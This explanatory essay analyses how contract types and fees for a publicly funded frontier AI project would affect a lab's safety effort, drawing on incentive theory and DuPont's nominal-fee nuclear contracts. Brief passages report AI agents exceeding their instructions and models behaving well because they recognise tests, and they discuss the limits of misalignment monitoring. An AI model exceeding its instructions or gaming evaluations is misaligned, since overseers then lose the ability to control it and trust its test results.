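# Contract types and fee structures as incentives for safety in contracted AI development

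## What are the main contract types, and who bears the risk under each?

Governments usually hire private companies to build new weapons, spacecraft and nuclear plants, and the contract determines how those companies earn their money. A government could buy frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) in the same way, by hiring a laboratory such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind to train and test a model for a public project. The choice of contract can then affect safety, because a lab that spends an extra month on testing, or halts the training of a model that has become dangerous, may lose its whole profit under one contract and nothing under another.

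*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that the United States and a group of allied countries found an organisation to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful human task more cheaply than people can. The members would stop training comparable models elsewhere, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and hire one or more companies to do the work. The project would hold a monopoly partly so that it could slow down, and the note places great value on being able to stop work for even a few months. The draft treaty also commits the project to a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties further development to adequate safeguards. But the treaty contains no terms of payment,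 which is a real gap because the project would rely on a company to pause work when the company might lose money on each pause.

The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, which set up the global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, member states governed Intelsat until its privatisation in 2001, the private company COMSAT managed it for the first 15 years, and outside companies competed for the contracts to develop its technology. So there is a precedent for an international body buying advanced technology from private firms.

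AI companies already pause at their own expense, temporarily halting training, release or both while they build safeguards or gather more evidence about a model. The trigger may be a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability, agreed in advance, at which further work needs stronger safeguards or must stop. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own safety rules. Because of that evidence and a recent security incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also kept its largest planned run on hold. In September, after AI agents had exceeded their instructions, it again stopped training its most advanced models and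 then held back a release (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI made these decisions itself, and it acted on Astra before it was sure that the model had met the threshold. A contract that tied money to a threshold would have to specify who decides whether a model has met it and how much evidence that decision requires.

### Cost, fee and moral hazard

Most of the vocabulary for paying contractors comes from US federal purchasing, especially Part 16 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general purchasing rules, whose current text is *FAR Overhaul*. An international buyer could use these terms without being subject to the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) explains that the FAR covers purchases for the direct use of the United States. Even US agencies can sometimes buy outside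 it, through agreements known as "other transactions".

Many large development contracts are cost-reimbursement contracts, in which the buyer repays the contractor's allowable costs. Under US rules, a cost is allowable if it is reasonable, belongs to the contract, follows the accounting standards and fits the contract's terms. For an AI lab, these costs would include salaries, electricity, the use of chips and outside testers' bills. The requirement that a cost belong to the contract could cause trouble, since the same researchers and data centres may also serve the lab's commercial products. The contractor's profit is the fee, which the buyer pays on top of allowable costs.

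Cost risk is the risk that the work will cost more than either side expected, and contract types differ largely in who bears it. Shifting this risk also changes behaviour. Moral hazard arises when one party decides how much to spend or how much care to take, while another bears the consequences and cannot fully observe the decision. If the buyer reimburses every dollar a contractor spends, the contractor has little reason to economise. The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026) is based mainly on this complaint. The executive order made fixed prices the default for US agencies but exempted research and development from its approval requirements.

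The crudest arrangement, which US law forbids, sets the fee as a percentage of actual cost. With an 8 per cent fee, a contractor that let a $1,000 million job grow to $1,100 million would increase its fee from $80 million to $88 million. A fixed price removes this incentive to let costs grow, but it lets the contractor keep whatever it saves, which creates an incentive to cut tests that the buyer never sees.

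### The contract types

A **fixed-price milestone contract** pays set sums for defined achievements, whatever they cost the contractor. An AI lab might receive one sum when it finishes training a model and another when the model passes an agreed set of tests. The lab pays for any overrun and keeps any saving, so each dollar cut from costs generally adds a dollar to profit, according to the Department of Energy's *Comparison of Major DOE Contract Types*. The buyer does not need to follow the lab's spending closely, but it must be able to define an acceptable result at the start and recognise one on delivery. This is hard when nobody can predict the model's abilities in detail, and the department considers fixed prices generally unsuitable for research and development. The buyer also still bears some risk, because if the lab runs out of money or gives up, the project has lost time and has no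 model.

Under a **cost-plus-fixed-fee contract**, the buyer repays allowable costs and adds a fee set in advance. The fee does not change with actual cost, so the buyer pays for overruns. The parties can adjust the fee if they change the work, but the contractor cannot raise it by working faster or more cheaply. The Department of Energy lists one remaining incentive to cut costs, which is that the fee becomes a larger share of total cost as cost falls. In practice, this matters mostly to a contractor that could use the freed staff and machines profitably elsewhere, as a frontier lab probably could.

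The contractor also has a weaker duty under a cost-reimbursement contract, because it must only make a good-faith effort to do the work within the estimated cost, whereas a fixed-price contract requires it to deliver. If it spends beyond the agreed ceiling without the buyer's approval, it does so at its own risk. In exchange for a looser specification, the buyer has to supervise more, by checking the accounts, monitoring the work and deciding whether to put in more money.

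Fixed-fee contracts come in two forms, completion and term. Under a completion contract, the contractor normally has to deliver a defined end product to receive the whole fee. Under a term contract, it supplies an agreed level of effort for an agreed period, and the buyer pays the fee at the end if the work is satisfactory. If a lab with a completion contract stops training for three months, it waits longer for part of its fee, and may never receive that part if the model proves too dangerous to finish. With a term contract, the lab could move its staff from training to safety research and still earn the fee on time, if the contract counts safety research as part of the agreed effort.

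An **incentive-fee contract** sets the fee by a formula that compares results, usually cost, with agreed targets. The buyer and contractor split any cost above or below the target according to a share ratio. At 80/20, the buyer bears 80 cents of each extra dollar and the contractor loses 20 cents of fee. The contractor earns more by finishing under the target cost and, if the contract allows for it, by beating a delivery date or technical target. The buyer's main difficulty is setting a believable target before work starts. A lab that talks the buyer into a generous cost estimate is rewarded for savings it never made, and the lab will usually know far more than the buyer about what a training run should cost.

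A **cost-plus-award-fee contract** repays costs and adds a fee that depends partly on the buyer's periodic judgment of performance. The fee may include a guaranteed base amount, and the contractor can earn all, some or none of the rest. The buyer again pays for overruns, though it can rate the contractor lower for poor cost control. Under *FAR Overhaul*, this type is for work too complex or uncertain for objective targets. The agency must publish its criteria in a plan, rate the contractor at stated intervals and pay no award fee if overall performance is below satisfactory. The government alone decides the award fee. The criteria must also relate to cost, schedule and technical performance, so a US agency that wanted to reward safety would probably have to define it as a form of technical performance.

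The buyer can leave more unspecified under this type of contract than under any formula, but needs officials who can tell good work from bad. The US Department of Energy relies on it for the contractors that run its laboratories. In its rule on *Types of contracts and fee arrangements*, the department nonetheless favours objective measures wherever feasible, on the ground that they give stronger incentives than subjective ones. It allows a guaranteed base fee only in limited circumstances or with a senior official's approval.

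Last, under a **nominal-fee contract**, the buyer repays the contractor's costs and adds a token fee, such as one dollar, or no fee. The buyer pays for overruns, and the contractor's profit is the same whatever the result. The Congressional Research Service says the no-fee version may suit research by universities and other nonprofits. A company would need some other reason to accept, such as public duty, reputation or knowledge it could use later. Firms sometimes agree to bear part of a project's cost because they expect to sell the resulting technology. A lab could not count on that under the Forethought proposal, in which the project would own the models and only a two-thirds vote could transfer the rights to a company. The buyer has to monitor costs as closely as under a fixed fee, but has no fee to withhold if it is dissatisfied.

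### The example contract

To compare the contract types, suppose a public project hires a lab to train and test a frontier model, and both sides expect the work to cost $1,000 million over 20 months. The lab could work for a fixed price of $1,100 million, or it could receive its costs plus one of four fees: a fixed $80 million; an incentive fee of $80 million at target, with an 80/20 share ratio; an award fee with a $20 million base and a pool of up to $100 million; or one dollar. Now suppose the work costs $1,100 million, and the buyer approves the extra spending under the cost-reimbursement contracts.

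| Contract | Lab's profit at target cost | Lab's profit after a $100 million overrun | Buyer's total payment after the overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $100 million | $0 | $1,100 million |
| Fixed fee | $80 million | $80 million | $1,180 million |
| Incentive fee | $80 million | $60 million | $1,160 million |
| Award fee | $20–120 million, by judgment | $20–120 million, by judgment | $1,120–1,220 million |
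| Nominal fee | $1 | $1 | $1,100 million plus $1 |

The incentive fee is set by the formula: 80 − 0.20 × (1,100 − 1,000) = 60. The award fee depends on the buyer's judgement. A buyer that blamed the lab for the overrun might pay little beyond the base fee, but awarding 80 per cent of the pool would bring the lab's profit to $100 million.

In most of these contracts, the reason for an overrun does not affect the fee. Spending in the example averages $50 million a month, so a two-month pause would cost $100 million if the lab kept paying for all its staff and chips. Careless planning or a long programme of extra tests could cost as much. In each case, the fixed-price lab would lose its entire profit, and the lab on the incentive fee would lose $20 million. Only the award fee lets the buyer consider the circumstances afterwards and treat a prudent pause differently from a blunder, and the lab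 would have to trust the buyer to do so.

The table also covers only one of the outcomes a public project would care about, which is cost discipline, or spending no more than the work requires. Another is speed, or how soon the lab reaches the agreed level of capability. Safety effort is work that lowers the chance of harm, such as testing, security, monitoring and readiness to stop, and it often takes both time and money. OpenAI reported that its tighter security in 2026 came at great cost and delayed its frontier research. It estimated that its new monitoring needed computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference computing (running models rather than updating them) being monitored. A lab that skipped such work would finish sooner and under budget, so on speed and cost it would look the same as a well-run lab.

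## Why can paying for results reduce safety effort?

A buyer that cannot tell a careful lab from a careless one might pay for what it can see, such as early delivery, and trust the lab to handle the rest. The best-known account of how this backfires is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of its examples is the dispute over paying schoolteachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect the bonus to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to neglect whatever the tests miss, such as curiosity and clear writing. A bonus for early delivery could similarly lead a lab to neglect safety.

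### The model

A buyer hires a lab, which chooses how much effort to put into speed (t1) and how much into safety (t2). Both draw on the same researchers, managers and computing time. The buyer benefits from both but can measure only speed, and its measurement equals t1 plus a random error. The buyer pays the lab a fixed sum plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured speed.

Effort also uses resources that the lab could put to other work. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the lab bears only the part the buyer does not repay, such as researchers' attention. The lab is also risk-averse. A larger bonus makes its pay depend more on measurement error, so the buyer has to compensate it for the added risk.

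The lab adds speed effort until one more unit would cost it more than the bonus. Nobody pays it for safety effort, so it does only as much of that as it is willing to do for its own reasons. The buyer foresees all this and picks the bonus that gives the largest joint gain, meaning the value of the work minus the lab's cost of effort and its cost of bearing risk. The fixed sum only divides that gain between them. The best bonus is then:

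α = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + rσ² × (C11 − C12²/C22))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Bonus for each unit of measured speed |
| B1 | Value to the buyer of one more unit of speed effort |
| B2 | Value to the buyer of one more unit of safety effort |
| C11 | How steeply the cost of an extra unit of speed effort rises as the lab does more of it |
| C22 | The same for safety effort |
| C12 | How much one more unit of either kind of effort raises the cost of an extra unit of the other |
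| r | How strongly the lab dislikes risk |
| σ² | Variance of the error in measuring speed |

The ratio C12/C22 is how much safety effort the lab gives up for each extra unit of speed effort. The numerator is therefore the value of speed minus the value of the safety lost to it. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when speed is hard to measure, when the lab is very risk-averse, or when its effort responds little to money.

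### A worked example

Let C11 and C22 equal 1, C12 equal 0.5, B1 equal 1 and rσ² equal 1. Each extra unit of speed effort then reduces safety effort by half a unit, and the formula reduces to (1 − 0.5 × B2) / 1.75. Suppose that without any bonus the lab would supply one unit of each kind of effort.

| Value of safety effort (B2) | Best bonus on speed | Speed effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
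| 0 | 0.57 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If finishing a month early were worth $20 million to a public project, the best bonus for that month would be about $11.4 million in the top row, $5.7 million in the middle row and nothing in the bottom row. The buyer in the bottom row still wants speed and can measure it. But each extra unit of speed is worth 1 and takes away half a unit of safety, which at 2 per unit is also worth 1, so the buyer gains nothing by paying for speed. If B2 were higher still, the formula would give a negative bonus, which is a penalty for speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a worker who can freely slow down would do so, which makes zero the practical minimum.

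The buyer that values safety most still pays no bonus even if the contractor is a large company that is not very averse to risk. With rσ² at zero, the best bonuses in the three rows become 1, 0.5 and 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the extreme case of a homeowner hiring a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder doesn't mind how it splits its hours between the two. Any bonus for finishing on time would then lead the builder to put all its effort into meeting the deadline, so the best contract is a fixed payment, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, while commercial construction contracts often do because commercial buyers can specify and check quality much better.

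### The assumption of unpaid safety effort

This argument depends on the lab doing some safety work without being paid extra for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people get some satisfaction from work up to a point, so a worker on a fixed wage still works and will divide their time as the employer asks. Without that assumption, their formula no longer applies. If the lab would do no safety work unpaid, a speed bonus cannot take any away, and removing the bonus would slow the lab without making it safer. The best bonus in the example is then B1 / (1 + rσ² × C11), or 0.5, whatever the value of B2.

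AI companies do some safety work at their own expense, as OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has published a list of safety measures from the past year that he says cost the company commercially, including strong safeguards against biological misuse. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that these measures were expensive but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them. The motive hardly matters for the incentive model, provided that it would persist under a public contract. Fear of losing customers after an accident might not persist if the project owned the AI model and the lab had no customers for it.

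A lab's commercial behaviour may not directly predict how much unpaid safety effort it would put into a project with a monopoly. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. If so, the same lab might put more unpaid safety effort into such a project than it does in the market, since it would have no rival to fall behind, though this is speculative.

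### Evidence from other industries

The evidence in the 1991 paper is about which contracts firms choose. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied companies in the electronic components industry, many of which used their own sales staff in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales. Most of the variables from a rival theory, such as the need for specialised training, had no significant effect. This fits the multitask model if salespeople also build goodwill that nobody can measure, because a company can pay its own staff a salary so that they don't neglect goodwill to earn commission.

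McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales, so they kept at least 90 cents of each extra dollar of sales. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus on sales or profit, though the restaurants were otherwise almost identical. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that franchisees own the long-term value of the restaurant and will look after it even with a strong incentive to increase sales, whereas a manager with the same incentive might run it down. A lab that builds a model for a public project to own looks more like the manager, which suggests giving it a weak bonus.

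These patterns are correlations, and other theories could explain some of them. They show only that firms behave as if the problem were real. Neither comparison measures whether people on fixed pay take more care, and neither involves rare disasters.

### Savings that harm unwritten quality

A lab that has enough attention for safety can also neglect it because the lab keeps the money it saves. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny model a service whose provider can invest in improving quality or in cutting costs, under a contract that cannot specify every aspect of quality. They find that a private contractor has a stronger incentive than a government employee to make both kinds of investment. But the contractor's incentive to cut costs is typically too strong, because it ignores the damage to any quality that the contract leaves out. They apply the model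 to private prisons.

In frontier AI, the unwritten part might be a test for a danger nobody foresaw when the parties signed. Suppose the lab could save $10 million by skipping such a test. Under the example contract, the lab would keep all $10 million with a fixed price, $2 million with the 80/20 incentive fee and nothing with a fixed fee. Economists call the fixed price a high-powered incentive, because the lab's pay varies a lot with measured results, and the fixed fee a low-powered one. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole that uses the same concern for quality to explain why governments use cost-plus contracts at all.

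The result about quality improvement also matters. A private lab may find better ways to test or monitor a model because it can profit from them, and a contract that removed the profit would remove that motive.

### When the harm exceeds what the lab can lose

A large penalty for accidents may not offset all this, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Shavell (2005) argues that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause will engage in the risky activity too often and take too little care. His model deals with individuals, though he expects many of the conclusions to hold for firms.

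Suppose a failure would cause $100 billion of harm, the lab could lose at most $20 billion, and a precaution costing $50 million would lower the chance of failure from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $100 million of expected harm, but it saves the lab only $20 million in expected penalties. If the lab could lose only its $80 million fee, the expected saving would be $80,000. For any plausible fee, the threat of losing it after a disaster would not be enough to make the lab take this precaution.

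A penalty for failing to take the precaution works much better than a penalty for the accident. If a lab that had taken proper care owed nothing, spending $50 million on the precaution would remove its entire 1 per cent chance of losing $20 billion. That is an expected saving of $200 million, so the lab would willingly pay for the precaution. However, the buyer would have to know what proper care was and be able to check it. The buyer should also check who has signed the contract, since a lab could put the work in a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell examines rules that require a party to own a minimum amount of assets before it may take part.

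### The case for stronger incentives

Weak incentives can also cause losses. In the worked example, the lab's speed effort falls from 1.76 to 1.00 when the buyer removes the bonus. If safety effort has no extra value (B2 = 0), this reduction brings no safety benefit, and the joint loss is about 0.38, more than a third of the value of a unit of speed effort. A buyer that pays the 0.57 bonus when safety is in fact worth 2 loses exactly the same amount. The model therefore doesn't support low-powered pay in general, and someone who thinks a lab already does enough testing can use it to argue for a speed bonus. The disagreement is about the size of B2. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, B2 could be far above anything in the table, but for routine engineering on the same contract it might be close to zero.

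Some safety work also helps a lab go faster. Monitoring may catch a faulty training run before it wastes a month of computing, and a model that follows instructions reliably may pass its acceptance tests sooner. The model represents this with a negative C12. When C12 is −0.5 and B2 is 1, the best bonus on speed rises from 0.29 to 0.86, because rewarding speed also leads the lab to do more safety work.

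This argument applies only when work on capability makes safety work easier for the lab, or the reverse. The buyer's need for a model that is both capable and safe is not enough, because the formula has no term for how the buyer values the two together. OpenAI's tighter security caused delays in 2026, which suggests that at least some of the most important safety work competes with speed, as pausing does by definition.

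### Other ways to protect safety effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider other remedies besides changing the bonus, such as separating the tasks. In their model, the buyer gives the easily measured work to one agent with strong incentives and the hard-to-measure work to another with weak ones. A project could hire one company to train an AI model on an incentive fee and another to test it on a fixed fee. But Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that some tasks cannot be split, such as producing a lot and producing it well. Much of AI safety is like this, because the people training a model decide what data to use, which warning signs to report and when to stop. An outside tester also depends on their cooperation, which the buyer cannot easily measure either.

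The model also implies that two agents should never share responsibility for a task. But it assumes the agents' work is interchangeable, so it leaves out the main benefit of a second tester, which is catching what the first one missed. Project leaders worried about catastrophe should probably ignore this result.

Another remedy is to restrict the lab's outside work. A lab on a fixed fee earns no more by doing better work for the project, but it can earn more by selling chatbots and coding tools, so it has a strong reason to assign its best people to those products. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, the less the pay for the main job depends on performance, the more side business the buyer should forbid. They give the example of a salesperson on commission, who can be allowed personal calls because wasted time reduces their own earnings, whereas an office worker on a fixed wage needs rules.

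For example, suppose each unit of effort on the project is worth 1 to the buyer, and t units of effort on commercial products earn the lab 2√t. If the lab's bonus is 0.8 per unit of project effort, it puts about 1.6 units into its products and earns 2.5 from them. That is more than the 1.6 that the project loses, so the buyer and the lab are jointly better off allowing the commercial work. If the bonus is 0.4, the lab puts in 6.25 units and earns 5, which is less than the 6.25 that the project loses, so a ban makes sense even though the products have not changed.

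In a public project, a low-powered fee should therefore come with restrictions on the lab's commercial work. The contract could reserve named researchers and a fixed amount of computing for the project, or stop the lab from developing competing models. The Forethought proposal bans training comparable models elsewhere, but a lab could presumably keep improving and selling its older ones. The lab's most profitable products would tempt it most to divert effort from the project, so they would be the first candidates for a ban, but they would also be the most expensive for the lab to give up.

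The last remedy is to measure safety better and pay for it directly. In the bottom row of the worked example, the buyer had no measure of safety and paid no bonus. If it could measure safety effort as precisely as speed, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula would give a bonus of about 0.93 on safety and 0.27 on speed. If the safety measure had four times as much error variance, the bonuses would fall to 0.39 and 0.11.

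### How well can a buyer measure safety at a frontier lab?

Some of the best evidence comes from METR, which independently evaluates the dangers of AI systems. In August 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

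Any fee based on outcomes might reward a lab for having a weak model. If a project paid its lab for each year without a disaster, the payments would seem justified until the model was strong enough for safeguards to matter. A buyer also cannot rely on what a lab chooses to publish. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

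The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Anthropic gave more access for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), supplying extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up its research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but still thought that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic kept confidential had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained very uncertain. If a public buyer had tied $50 million to that threshold, it might have ended up in a dispute that neither side could settle with data, even if it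 had insisted on seeing all the evidence.

A model can also earn the lab a good test score without being safe, if it behaves well because it has recognised the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden capabilities, than the company believes.

A buyer can more easily measure what a lab puts into safety, such as the computing used for monitoring, the hours that outside testers had with a model, or the time it takes to shut down a training run. These measures are useful as minimum requirements, and a lab that fails to meet them has plainly underinvested. Basing a bonus on them brings the teacher's problem back within safety work, because a lab paid by the number of tests has a reason to run many easy ones and put off the difficult one that might stop the project. An award fee is attractive because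 an official who understood the work could discount the easy tests, provided that the official's judgment is sound.

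## What did the nominal-fee contracts of the early nuclear programme achieve?

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, the US programme to build an atomic bomb, hired the chemical company DuPont to build and run the first full-scale plutonium plant, at Hanford in Washington State. DuPont received its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and it took a second contract for a one-dollar fee in 1950. These are the best-known cases of a private company developing a dangerous new technology for a government without profit. An AI lab on the same terms would lose no fee by testing longer or pausing.

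### How DuPont came to work for a dollar

General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, approached DuPont in the autumn of 1942 because it designed and built its own plants. The company hesitated, according to *DuPont Company*, a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's document service. The physics was outside its experience, the work would need engineers it could hardly spare, and its own review found poor odds of regular production even by 1945. Groves told the executives that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. They agreed, and he issued a letter of intent on 1 December.

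DuPont refused a profit. It had supplied 40 per cent of the smokeless powder that the Allies used in the First World War, and critics later called it a "merchant of death". Its president, Walter Carpenter, recalled that the company feared the same accusation, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. DuPont also gave up all patent rights and declared that it would leave the atomic weapons business after the war. In exchange, it insisted on full control of the plutonium work and protection against losses.

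Groves wrote in his memoir that the parties added the dollar "for purely legal reasons" (reproduced in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, 2025). He did not explain them, but one possible reason is an old US law that limits when agencies can accept voluntary services.

### What the government paid

According to Smyth's official wartime history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, DuPont received a fixed fee of $1.00 and all its costs, including allowances for head-office overheads, and had to return any part of the allowances that it did not spend. The duty to return unspent allowances probably mattered more than the size of the fee, because a generous overhead allowance can hide a profit. An AI lab working for one dollar could also hide a profit by renting its own chips to the project above cost, unless the contract prohibited it.

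Accounts differ on when DuPont received its one-dollar fee. Groves wrote that the government paid it soon after Japan's surrender in 1945, but that auditors then asked DuPont to return 33 cents because the contract had not run its full term. Time magazine reported in 1950 that the government had paid only the month before, because terminating the contract took so long. Both could be true if the auditors' objection kept the account open for five years, though neither source mentions this. Either way, DuPont earned at most a dollar on a plant that cost about $350 million.

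The second contract was for the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina, which made tritium and plutonium for hydrogen bombs. DuPont agreed only after President Truman asked in writing. *Time* described the fee as "another dollar", while *Savannah River Site Cold War*, a history of the site, calls it a dollar a year. DuPont stayed until 1989, so its total fee was between one dollar and about forty.

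Because the fee was so small, DuPont and the government argued about costs instead. A contractor that makes no profit can still be generous to its staff with the buyer's money. When DuPont was leaving Savannah River, it asked the government to fund $75 million in severance pay for 6,500 employees. By the Energy Department's count, all but 37 of them would move to comparable jobs with the next contractor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wants $75 Million in Severance for 6,500 Who Aren’t Losing Jobs* (1988). DuPont replied that the government had promised in 1950 to pay all its costs.

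### Indemnity in place of a fee

DuPont also received an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses and liabilities, which was worth far more than a normal fee. Carpenter called the conceivable losses "appalling—cataclysmic". Groves explained that ordinary insurance was impossible because insurers spread large risks among many firms, and secrecy prevented the government from informing them. Even a fully informed insurer could not have estimated the chance of an accident, the damage, or how many years might pass before anyone fell ill. So the government assumed all the unusual hazards, put a fund for smaller claims under DuPont's control, and gave the company a copy of a letter about the arrangement that President Roosevelt had initialled.

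An indemnity can replace a fee, as in the earlier example of a lab with a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 billion. The lab's expected loss is $200 million, so taking the job for a fixed fee of $80 million would leave it $120 million worse off, on average, than refusing it. With a full indemnity, the lab would be no worse off taking the job for one dollar, so any other reason to do the work would be enough for it to accept.

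The drawback is that the indemnity also removes the financial penalty for carelessness. Under DuPont's terms, the lab in that example would have no financial reason to take the $50 million precaution or to skip it, because the precaution would save the lab nothing and the buyer would repay its cost. The lab's level of care would then depend on its own standards and on what the buyer asks for.

DuPont's departure from Savannah River suggests that the indemnity stood in for a fee. In October 1987 the company announced that it would not renew its contract, complaining that the government seemed to be moving away from total protection against liability, "which is critical to us". Department of Energy inspectors later found that its successor, Westinghouse, received more than $130 million in fees over five years, and that its fees for the last six months were over three times those for the first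 six. This evidence is only suggestive, since DuPont also said that its expertise was no longer unique and that the work had become controversial. Westinghouse may also have had less reason to forgo a fee because, unlike DuPont, it had no reputation as a "merchant of death" to overcome.

A buyer that pays no fee also has little to offer a contractor that wants to leave. DuPont asked to be replaced at Hanford in September 1945, and left the next year despite a strong plea from the Secretary of War. A similar departure could badly disrupt an AI project if only one or two labs could do the work. But a lab that loses nothing by quitting can more credibly refuse to continue a training run it considers dangerous.

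### The other contractors

The Manhattan Project and its civilian successor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), struck different bargains with other institutions.

| Contractor and site | Payment above direct costs | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont, Hanford, 1942–46 | $1 | Full indemnity; protection from charges of profiteering |
| DuPont, Savannah River, 1950–89 | $1, or $1 a year | Full indemnity |
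| General Electric, Hanford, from 1946 | Uncertain | A government-owned nuclear laboratory near its own works |
| AT&T's Western Electric, Sandia, from 1949 | No fee | Reputation; possible political goodwill |
| University of California, Los Alamos, from 1943 | Overheads, no profit | Scientific prestige |
| Union Carbide, Oak Ridge | Normal fixed fee | Experience of a new industry |

General Electric's reward was partly know-how. According to OSTI, the contract under which it replaced DuPont at Hanford also had it build and run the Knolls laboratory, five miles from a company site. *Plutonium Production* (Physics Today, 1951) reported that the AEC later extended the arrangement for both places to June 1956. A company interested in selling nuclear power stations could expect to learn a lot from this work, even if it made little money on the contract itself.

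Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T, agreed to run the Sandia weapons laboratory in New Mexico after Truman asked AT&T to perform a public service. The Justice Department was then suing to separate the two companies. DuPont faced three antitrust suits when it accepted the Savannah River contract. *Time* listed the suits among DuPont's reasons for reluctance, because a bigger DuPont would strengthen the government's case. But a company in that position might also hope that national service would earn it goodwill in Washington. AI labs that face lawsuits and new regulation could have the same mixed motives, so a buyer should not assume that a lab working without a fee expects no other benefit.

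Unlike a corporate contractor, the University of California had no shareholders to pay, though universities and other nonprofits later received fees too.

The companies' most important motive was probably the war, or the Cold War after it. Groves told DuPont's executives that Germany and its allies might soon have the materials for a bomb, and that success would save tens of thousands of American lives by shortening the war. He always believed that this last argument persuaded them, according to the extracts on Isegoria. But a company that works for nothing in order to win a race has a strong motive to hurry. If a government recruited an AI lab by warning that a rival country was about to build AGI, the lab might rush just as much as one with a bonus for early delivery.

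DuPont also gave up less than a frontier lab would, although by one estimate the Manhattan Project eventually occupied 90 per cent of DuPont's engineering staff. The company's main products were explosives, chemicals and nylon, and a plutonium plant did not compete with them for customers. A frontier lab would be contributing the staff, chips and knowledge behind its main products, and might have to stop developing new ones, so it could forgo enormous returns.

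### Safety at Hanford

James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, defended the agency's contracts in the 1960s against officials who wanted stronger cost incentives. He argued in *Economy in Government Contracting* that because the contractor cannot profit from lower costs, "there is no incentive to cut corners on safety". He was defending his own agency's practice, and he applied the argument to fixed fees of any size, but DuPont's early record seems to support him.

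Carpenter was unhappy with the original plan to put the reactors at Oak Ridge, about 20 miles from Knoxville, Tennessee. The physicists worried less, and one of them, Eugene Wigner, thought reactors could safely stand on the Potomac near Washington. Groves chose Hanford instead, partly for its isolation and partly for its electricity supply. The site criteria required at least 20 miles between the hazardous area and any town of more than a thousand people, and at least 10 miles between the plant and the employees' village.

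DuPont also rejected the physicists' first design, which used helium to cool the reactor, and chose water. The reasons Smyth lists include the danger of leaking radioactive gas and the difficulty of getting large blowers quickly. Plans for the water-cooled plant included controls to shut a reactor down fast if the water supply failed, and basins to hold used cooling water until its radioactivity faded enough for it to go back into the Columbia River.

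DuPont's most famous precaution was to add about 500 spare tubes to each reactor, beyond the 1,500 that physicists insisted were enough for its uranium fuel. When the first reactor started in September 1944, it kept shutting itself down because the reaction produced xenon, a gas that absorbs the neutrons needed to keep the reaction going. The engineers fixed this by loading fuel into the spare tubes, which supplied enough neutrons to overcome the xenon.

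These tubes saved the schedule and made the plant more reliable, though reliability is not quite the same as safety. A fixed-price contractor would have had to pay for 500 tubes that the scientists considered unnecessary. But DuPont would have recovered the cost under any cost-reimbursement contract, including one with a normal fee. The episode therefore supports reimbursing the cost of precautions, but provides little evidence on whether the fee should be one dollar or several million.

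According to the museum's history, DuPont completed the whole project without a major accident and was already known as one of the safest companies in the chemical industry. The history traces this to DuPont's founder, who built his house a few hundred yards from his gunpowder works. The safety record may therefore reflect Groves's choice of a careful company rather than the nominal fee. No profit-making contractor ran a second plutonium plant to compare with Hanford, and Union Carbide's uranium plant at Oak Ridge had different hazards.

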